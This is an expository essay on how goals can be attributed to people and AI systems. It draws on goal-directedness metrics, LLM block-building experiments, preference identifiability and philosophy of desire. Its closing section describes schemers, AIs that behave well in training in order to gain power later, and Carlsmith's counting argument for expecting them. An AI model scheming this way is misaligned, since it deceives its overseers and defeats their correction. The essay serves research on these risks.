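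People can be asked about their goals, but research on "choice blindness" has shown that their explanations of their own choices can be wrong. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons. Some of those reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they cannot have caused the original choice. Choosing between two strangers' faces is trivial, however, and someone who had gone out to hear a concert would surely notice if an usher showed her into a lecture instead.

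Asking people what they intend to do is more useful. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, so intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Habit may explain part of this correlation, since someone who already runs every morning will both intend to run tomorrow and do so. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation was 0.22.

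Correlations cannot show how much intentions contribute to behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers had randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the behaviour than about 64%.

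This is good evidence that intentions help to cause behaviour, although some treatments may also have worked in other ways, such as by making people more confident. It is also a reason to keep the predictive and causal claims separate. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that how well something predicts behaviour does not show how much changing it would change behaviour.

Most of this research is about intentions to do something specific. Conner and Norman distinguish the intention to exercise five times a week from the intention to get fit. Someone can skip most of the exercise and still have the goal of getting fit, so failing to carry out an intention is only weak evidence that a person lacks the goal it was meant to achieve.

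### Scoring how well a goal predicts an AI's choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of inference into a measurement of AI systems. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The score measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random, so it allows for the possibility that the agent has no goal.

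In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it is optimizing a utility function $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how a mouse pursuing $U$ would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, so that the hypothesis contains nothing except the goal and the level.
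2. Find the level that best predicts the real mouse, which here is the one that reaches the cheese 80% of the time.
3. Compare the accuracy of that prediction with the accuracy of a random guess.

For an agent that makes several decisions, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is how the agent really behaves, $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $U$ with competence $\beta$ would make decision $D$ in the same situation, and $n_D$ is the number of options. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For the mouse, the first term averages $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$, and a coin toss gives $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random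 would score 0.

A researcher who does not know what the agent might be pursuing can search many utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both methods on simulated agents that had to cross a grid of 40 squares while wind sometimes blew them towards a cliff. They first made the agents act at random some of the time. The score for the reward they had set was 2.4 with 10% random moves and 0.2 with 50%.

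They then widened the target region from one square to four and tested an agent that behaved optimally each time.

| Squares in the target region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward roughly halved, although the agent was doing as well as possible in every case. When a target is large, many kinds of behaviour will reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, and a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better. (In the first row, the search did not find the best goal, which it cannot guarantee to do.)

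The results depend heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly that, much as the bottle cap has the behavioural objective of doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to score a language model on the text it produces. An agent may also score low because nobody thought of its real goal. The score applies only to the situations in which the agent acted. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one might not, but their score does not test for this.

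### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might score low however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate motivation from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

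$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices would achieve, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, random pairs average 15 cm, and the model could average 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is $(16.5 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.75$.

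$R_{\text{able}}$ is the difficult quantity to estimate. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing each ability separately. In their simulated world of blocks, a model could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

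Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poor towers without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when it also had to come up with the plan.

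The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could have done. Developers have since replaced all eight models with far more capable ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

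A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring blocks many times. Similarly, the people who kept pressing for a snack they were full of may have had some other reason to press. The score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. The argument from human brains is about goals that a network acquired in training, and a model could have such a goal and still score anything from 0 to 1.

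### One behaviour, many possible goals

All these methods assume that agents are roughly rational, or that their mistakes are random. But people's mistakes are often systematic, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

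They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$, and for every possible $R$ there is some $p$ that produces the same $\pi$. At least four accounts would fit everything the concert-goer does:

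- She wants to hear the concert and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid the concert and always does the opposite of what would help her.
- She wants nothing and just happens to behave like this.
- She wants, at every moment, to make exactly the movement she is making.

Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. They show that choosing the simplest account does not help either, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the account. The second account differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as simple. The last two accounts can be derived directly from her behaviour and are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account, in which she loves music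 but always underestimates how long the bus will take, also has to describe her biases, so it is probably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the whole result requires a reasonable choice of programming language.

MacDermott and colleagues' score has the same limitation. The mouse's score is 0.19 both for wanting the cheese and for wanting to avoid it but usually failing. They mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, but this would assume that agents tend to succeed.

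The problem applies to people as much as to AI, and Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people. They note that people still often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. The outcome devaluation tests depended on one such assumption, that a rat wants a food less after the food has made it ill. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these assumptions differ between cultures, and that even one person's judgements can differ from one occasion to another.

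There is also a more direct answer to the second account. If wanting something consists partly in tending to bring it about, then someone who reliably brings about the concert and never avoids it does not want to avoid it. This rules out complete reversals but does not settle more ordinary cases. The student who never opens her books might want the degree but lack willpower, or she might no longer want it, and both happen in real life.

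### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes generous assumptions: the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was trained. But the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works beyond that setting.

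Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects how patients do, and 40% of the patients in training had one particular level of it. The AI is then to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree about everything in training and disagree about the new patients. Working through their equations gives these shares of patients who do well:

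| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that had learned the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that had learned the second would choose treatment 0. Both have the goal of patients doing well, and no record of their behaviour in training could distinguish them. This is because 60% of the patients in training had a different blood pressure from the new patients, and the data don't show how those 60% would have fared with the new patients' blood pressure.

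Sometimes an observer can still rule out a decision. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could believe treatment 1 to have over treatment 0 is

$$P_1(z, \text{well}) + P_0(z, \text{not well}) - 1,$$

where $P_1(z, \text{well})$ is the share of patients on treatment 1 who had the blood pressure in question and did well, and $P_0(z, \text{not well})$ is the share on treatment 0 who had it and did not. With the training data above, this is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, so the AI might believe that treatment 1 is considerably worse. But if 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, the two shares might have been 0.8 and 0.5. The result would then be 0.3, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Prediction is safer the more the new situation resembles what the agent has already met.

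Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows that the world has changed but not how. The same is true if the AI pursues a goal of its own whose relation to the intended one is unknown. The maze network that heads for red things is such an agent, since in training it behaved the same as a network that heads for doors. If the observer knows that the two goals usually agree, past behaviour still sets some weaker limits.

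Predicting what people will do is difficult for the same reason. When the concert-goer's bus breaks down, her friends expect her to take a taxi, but she won't if she believes the taxi drivers are on strike. Her friends usually predict her correctly because they can guess what she believes about the city and have seen her deal with other mishaps. Bellot and colleagues' results similarly imply that we can narrow the range of what an agent might do in one setting if we know how it behaves in several others, or if we know something about how the causes in its model of the world fit together.

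### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score.

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse in a grid to show when behaviour gives no evidence of a goal. If the grid has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it wants some. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Their score for goal-directedness is 0 in such cases whatever the mouse does, which seems right for a measure of evidence. Similarly, a person can wish for the sun to rise tomorrow, but nobody could tell this from what they do, and it would be odd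 to say that they were pursuing it.

A more serious objection is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how one could in general distinguish an agent that pursues a state of affairs from one that pursues the same state with one further condition. For example, the wide goal and the narrow one both described the simulated agent that went to the nearest squares of its target region.

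This objection applies equally to people. The concert-goer may want to hear this soloist, to hear any good music, or to spend an evening out of the house. But experiments can answer many such questions. If someone replaces the cheese with another food, the mouse will either go for it or not. Adams and Dickinson gave rats an aversion to one of two foods to test whether the rats pressed for that food in particular. Some goals may still be impossible to tell apart by anything the agent would ever do, and then there may be no fact about which of them it has. That would make the goal somewhat vague, but there would still be a fact about whether the concert-goer is trying to get to the concert hall or to the airport.

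Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual methods treat an agent as if it were alone. If there are two mice in the grid, one may move away from the cheese because it cannot smell it or because it wants to mislead the other. To find out which, an observer has to consider what each mouse believes about the other's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes too long to carry out. People constantly face this problem and cope by limiting how far they reason, to no more than two or three levels in research that Rajcic and Søgaard cite. An observer can make the same approximation for an AI, but will make some errors.

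Their last argument is that something other than goals may cause goal-directed behaviour. They cite a study of mice in which brain activity tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, which they take to mean that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. They also raise separate objections to looking for goals inside a network. They propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching how the agents behave together, instead of trying to detect goals. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

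A researcher has to choose the outcomes, the possible goals and the standard of rationality before calculating a score. Once those choices are fixed, anyone who does the calculation for the mouse will get 0.19, and a goal that predicts badly will score badly even if the researcher favours it. If the need for such choices ruled out any objective fact about goals, it would rule it out for people too. The second premise of the argument from human brains, that people truly have goals, would then fail along with the conclusion about networks.

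## Whether a goal must be a distinct state inside the agent

Someone who knew the concert-goer's every movement and the state of every neuron in her brain could still ask what makes it true that she wants to hear the concert. Philosophers have given three main answers. Representational realists say it is a state inside her, interpretationists say it is a pattern in what she does, and dispositionalists say it is her tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. The second premise of the argument from brains to networks is that people truly have goals, and the three answers differ in how much must be true of the brain for that premise to hold.

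Philosophers usually write about beliefs and desires, which they call propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards something that could be the case, such as the concert starting at eight. Not every desire is a goal, but a goal involves a desire that guides action, so an account of what it takes to have a desire applies to goals too.

### A representation with a job to do

Jerry Fodor, the best-known representational realist, held that to want to hear the concert is to have an inner representation of hearing it that functions as a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote the conditions he set in 1987 for a psychological theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. It has to posit states that:

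- represent something, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied;
- have causal powers;
- mostly behave as everyday psychology expects, for instance by leading people to do what they believe will get them what they want.

The representation "I am in the concert hall at eight" could be a belief, a hope or a fear. It is a desire if it makes a person look for ways to get there and stops doing so once she has arrived. The "belief box" and "desire box" that philosophers sometimes speak of stand for the roles that representations play, not places in the brain. A computer may scatter one document across a disk, among fragments of other documents, and the user can still open, change or delete that document by itself. Fodor's theory requires wants to be distinct in this sense, but it doesn't require a brain region that holds them, so the failure to find one is not evidence against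 the theory.

One argument for the theory is that anyone who can want Ann to beat Bob at chess can also want Bob to beat Ann. This makes sense if the mind builds representations from reusable parts, as people build sentences from words. If each want were an unstructured whole, it would be a coincidence that anyone who can have one of these wants can also have the other.

People attribute goals to systems that don't seem to represent them, which is the main difficulty for the view that a goal must be a distinct state inside the agent. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess programmer who said that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and would help an opponent, but nothing in the program represented that aim. The tendency emerged from rules about other things. Fodor replied that his theory covers only thoughts that figure in an agent's reasoning.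 Since bringing the queen out early never figures in the program's reasoning, the aim needs no representation and causes nothing.

The reply is consistent, but it means some useful goal attributions are not literally true. The maze network that heads for red things might be like the chess program. Going for red things would then be its behavioural objective, but a representational realist would deny that it wants to reach them.

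### A pattern in what people do

Interpretationists start with how one person makes sense of another. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a stranger's language, beliefs or desires. Joining a queue at a box office suggests that the stranger wants to hear the concert, but only if she believes the queue leads to tickets. The interpreter must therefore work out her beliefs and desires together, looking for the set that makes her behaviour as a whole most reasonable. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way all there is to know about what she believes.

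Philosophers disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter can use only behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. Lewis's interpreter could therefore use brain scans or inspect a network's activations. Chalmers notes that approaches based on behaviour alone have gradually fallen out of favour.

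Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He considered any system that this stance predicts well to be "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To explain why this is more than a convenient way of speaking, he imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A woman takes a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, after a gigantic calculation, but they will have missed that the husband would have arrived with wine by almost any route and from almost any shop.

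In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed a test of when such a pattern exists: some description of the data must be shorter than a complete record of it, even if nobody has thought of that description. One can put the test in numbers. Suppose a record contains $n$ choices between left and right, which take $n$ bits to write out. A description that is $L$ bits long and wrong about a fraction $e$ of the choices captures a pattern if

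$$L + n\,H(e) < n, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

where $n\,H(e)$ is roughly the cost of listing its mistakes. Take 1,000 turns by the concert-goer and a goal that takes 100 bits to state. If the goal gets 5% of her turns wrong, the total is about 386 bits, a large saving. If it gets 30% wrong, the total is 981 bits, and she barely fits the pattern. At 50% the description is longer than the record.

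A goal also has to explain behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. Someone could say that the man who rides the Thursday bus wants to hear music, but "he always takes the same bus" might be shorter and just as accurate. Dennett applied the same reasoning to simple devices, and held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system makes sense only when this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

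Interpretationism easily explains how people can have goals without a goal store, and Belrose and Pope draw on Dennett for their view of goals in AI. But two descriptions can compress someone's behaviour about equally well while attributing different goals and counting different actions as mistakes. Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about which description is right. It is also unclear how a goal could cause behaviour if it is only a pattern in that behaviour. Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not act for that reason. He thought that when someone does act for a reason, the reason causes the action.

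### A profile that someone can fit in part

Dispositionalists also judge by what a person would do, but they put less weight on interpretation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A concert-goer who boards the wrong bus still wants to hear the concert, because that bus would have taken her to the hall if she had been right about its route.

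Stalnaker's definition covers only action, but Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, adds feelings and thoughts. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Something in the brain causes those tendencies, but having them is what makes the person an extravert. Schwitzgebel is writing about belief, but his account extends naturally to wanting. The concert-goer tends to buy tickets, would be disappointed if the soloist cancelled, and would conclude that she should leave early if she heard of a bus strike. Wanting to hear the concert is having enough tendencies of this kind.

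Dispositionalism deals well with unclear cases because a person can fit a dispositional profile in part. A student who says she will finish her degree but hasn't opened a textbook for two years has some of the tendencies of someone who wants the degree and lacks others. A dispositionalist can say that she partly wants it and that there is no further fact to discover, whereas a representational realist has to say that the representation either is present and working as a desire or is not.

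Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns why people attribute beliefs at all. Suppose some people had very unusual brains but acted, felt and thought just like everyone else, and scientists said that they "schmelieved" things instead of believing them. In everyday life, people would still want a word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, and would use it far more than the separate words for each group. He thinks "belief" is already that shared word.

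The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that is a problem for accounts based only on action. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't enjoy the sound and sees nothing good about it. On Stalnaker's definition he wants the radios on, but that seems wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. The Parkinson's patients who gambled compulsively may raise the same question in real life, since a person can be driven to the casino without finding it appealing.

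Schwitzgebel can say that the man with the radios fits only part of the profile. But then an agent without conscious experiences could never fully want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think requiring conscious experience is too strict, because someone could act purely from duty, without any pleasure, and because people could plausibly learn that aliens had desires before knowing whether the aliens were conscious.

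### An argument that people have no goals

Some philosophers have used neural networks to cast doubt on human beliefs and desires. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon did so in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), where "folk psychology" means the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Their argument has four steps:

1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as discrete. A person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can cause an action while others play no part.
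2. Some neural networks store information without any discrete states that correspond to the separate things they have learned.
3. If human minds are networks of this kind, nothing in them matches what everyday psychology means by beliefs and desires.
4. In that case, people have no beliefs or desires.

They supported the first step with the example of Alice, who wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. She goes to the office. It seems possible that she went only to talk to her assistant, even though she also wanted to send email and would have had reason to go for that alone. If so, the two desires must be able to act separately.

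For the second step, they trained a small network with 16 input units, 4 units in the middle and 1 output unit to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. They then trained a second network of the same size on those sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra sentence. In both, nearly every weight contributed to every answer, so it made no sense to ask which stored sentence had caused a particular answer.

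Alignment writers reason that people have goals but no goal store, so having a goal does not require one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reason in the opposite direction. They assume that having a goal requires a discrete state, and conclude that if people have no such states, they have no goals. A reader who accepts that brains lack these states has to give up either the assumption that people have goals or the assumption that goals require discrete states.

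But the two arguments depend on different facts about the brain. Someone could have a discrete state for each thing she wants and still have no single component that holds whichever goal is current. Showing that the brain has no goal store would therefore not establish Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conclusion. They would need evidence that people's wants have no discrete basis at all. They did not claim to have that evidence, and their conclusion was conditional on how the mind turns out to work.

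One reply is that a network can have discrete patterns even when each pattern extends over many units. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) gives their error rate as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity that represented one square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The network had no separate component for each square, yet its information about one square could change independently of the others and affect its moves.

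Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated an appeal to patterns of activity, and pointed out that activity is brief, while people keep their beliefs when they are asleep. Lasting information has to be in the weights, and the evidence that weights hold distinct beliefs is mixed. Chalmers describes how researchers edited one middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had gained a single new belief. But when the prompt began with Rome and asked for the name of its tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. The change was more specific than the 1990 networks would suggest, but less complete than a change of belief in a person. These experiments concern information about the world, and a network might store goals differently.

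Another reply is that everyday psychology isn't committed to discrete inner causes. People say that Alice went to the office because she wanted to see her assistant, but as Schwitzgebel points out, they also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility isn't a separate part of the glass. Alice's case is harder because she has two desires at once, and an explanation has to identify which one she acted on. A dispositionalist could look at further tendencies, such as whether she would have stayed at home if her assistant had been away. If she would have gone for either reason alone, this test fails. The answer may then depend on what she was thinking about on the way, or perhaps nothing settles it.

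Even if everyday psychology is wrong about the nature of desires, the fourth step doesn't follow. People once thought the stars were lights fixed to a dome, and they were wrong about what stars are, but stars exist. Schwitzgebel discusses Krzysztof Posłajko, who accepts that ordinary people think of beliefs as stored inner causes. Posłajko thinks that if no such causes exist, people should revise the concept, but they can still truthfully say what others believe. Stich himself later gave up the argument for a related reason. The backward version of the precedent is therefore weaker than it first appears. We can be much more certain that people buy concert tickets because they want to hear concerts than that wanting requires a discrete state.

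### A machine that looks everything up

Even if attributing goals doesn't require discrete inner states, behaviour may not be all that counts. In 1981, Ned Block tested the idea that only behaviour matters by imagining programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a line, their machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. The machine could pass for a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

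A similar case for goals is a robot with a table that lists every sequence of things the concert-goer might see and hear on her journey and, next to each, the movement she would make next. The robot would adapt to a breakdown, a sick soloist or a change of hall just as she would, so it would pass the tests of both outcome devaluation and contingency degradation. But the table's entries share no stored representation of the concert, so changing one entry would alter only one movement in one situation.

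The predictive claim is as true of the robot as of the woman, so anyone who denies that the robot wants to hear the concert must require more than behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a form of interpretationism that adds background conditions, one of which could be that the system doesn't work by looking up answers. A philosopher could instead accept that the robot wants to hear the concert. Schwitzgebel notes that on accounts based only on outward behaviour, even an entity made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted as a believer would. On his own account, an entity without experiences would be an in-between case at best.

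Nobody could build the robot, because its table would be too large. If the concert-goer could notice any of 1,000 things in each minute of an hour's journey, the table would need $1{,}000^{60} = 10^{180}$ entries for complete journeys, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Any real agent that copes with so many situations has to reuse something from one situation to the next. So although Block's machine counts against defining goals by behaviour, it hardly weakens behaviour as evidence. The devaluation tests are still good evidence that rats have inner states about food, although those states need not be distinct representations of the kind Fodor had in mind.

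A small lookup table is possible, however, and a network could memorize responses to the situations it meets most often. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this objection to language models and cite evidence that networks often do more than memorize. One small network, trained to add numbers that wrap around as on a clock face, first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones, but developed a general method after much more training. In another test, researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the Othello network's training games, and the network did equally well in games that started with that move.

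### Goals in language models

Some AI systems literally meet even Fodor's requirements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with text files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like, then used their suggestions. The sentence stating this goal represents something, helps to cause the agent's behaviour and does so roughly as everyday psychology would predict.

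Such an agent has a goal store. If someone replaced "party" in the file with "chess tournament", the agent would presumably start organizing a tournament with the same knowledge of the town. But the store is part of the program around the network, and programmers write its content, so it is not evidence that the network learned a goal of its own in training. Some philosophers also doubt that a stored goal is enough for a desire. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin argued in 2024 that a desire must play a much richer role than representing a goal, and that existing language agents probably fall short.

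A language model by itself has no such file. Goldstein and Levinstein think these models clearly represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They regard instability as potentially the most serious objection. A small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see it as pursuing one goal by various means. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5, a model from early 2025, whether waffles were better than eggs, it sometimes said yes and sometimes no. Developers have since released much more capable models. People are also unstable, as the students' reversals between bets showed.

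Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to answer the objection. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goals, so a model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another has not changed its goals. Or the model's varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The difference matters for the argument from brains to networks because a goal that exists only within a conversation usually comes from the user's instructions, whereas the network would have acquired a lasting goal of pleasing the user during training.

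Coding agents strengthen the case for attributing goals to neural networks, because they work through long programming tasks by making plans, running tests and trying again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users set these agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and the agents' behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions rather than a unified set of desires. The first two sometimes apply to people too. The volunteers who imagined being on a desert island adopted the experimenter's goals at once, and a person who will forget an afternoon can still pursue a goal during it. The third is a better reason for doubt, although human behaviour also combines habits, drives and plans.

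*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) defends a firmer interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if these are part of the best theory of its behaviour, even if it lacks structured internal representations. Goldstein compares desires with tectonic plates, which geologists accept as real because they help explain the geological evidence. He and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to the agent in a particular conversation, not to the model as a whole. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) likewise holds that interpretationism requires only patterns in a system's overall behaviour, not a particular internal state for each belief or intention.

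Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which researchers would look inside a system and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Current methods detect beliefs much more easily than goals. Researchers can train a probe to detect whether a network represents a square as black because they have examples in which they know the colour. A probe for goals would need examples in which they already knew the network's goals, which is what they are trying to find out.

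Chalmers doesn't think a system must be built around beliefs and desires to have them, and mentions Ramsey, Stich and Garon as taking a different view. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he suggests using broader notions, on which even a thermostat has a goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says language models have "quasi-desires", which he ties to individual conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but as a stipulation, not a theory of what belief is. These terms are useful for discussing how a model will behave, but since quasi-desires are a matter of definition, attributing them to a system cannot settle whether it has the kind of desires that people have.

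Looking inside the network may not settle the question either. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that even if researchers found an internal state in a language model that played the role of a desire, they would still need behavioural evidence before attributing the desire to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence. They think the question is easier for representational realists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a network's internals and still have much to learn from them.

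### What each position requires

The three positions make different demands on someone who says that the concert-goer, or a network, has a goal:

| Position | Predictive claim | Causal claim | Location claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational realism | Usually true, because of the inner state | Required | Not required, but each want must be a distinct state |
| Interpretationism | Required | Required by Davidson for acting on a want, but not by Dennett | Not required |
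| Dispositionalism | Required, but can hold in part | Behaviour must change with the outcome, but no inner state about the outcome is required | Not required |

Representational realism comes closest to the location claim. If the concert-goer's want is a distinct state, someone could in principle remove it without changing her other wants. But she could have hundreds of such states, formed and discarded as needed, without any one component that holds her current goal.

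All three positions therefore support the inference from people to the conclusion that having a goal does not require a goal store, and would do so even if neuroscientists found a goal store in the human brain. They disagree about what evidence would show that a particular network has a goal. An interpretationist could accept a stable pattern in the network's behaviour across many new situations as sufficient, while a representational realist would also need evidence that a state representing the outcome helps to produce that behaviour.

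## The dispute over whether an AI needs a goal store to have a goal

Alignment writers disagree about much the same thing as the philosophers, but they want to use the answer to predict how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith sets out one reason to expect schemers, known as the counting argument. A huge variety of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. So there are "more" ways for training to end in a schemer.

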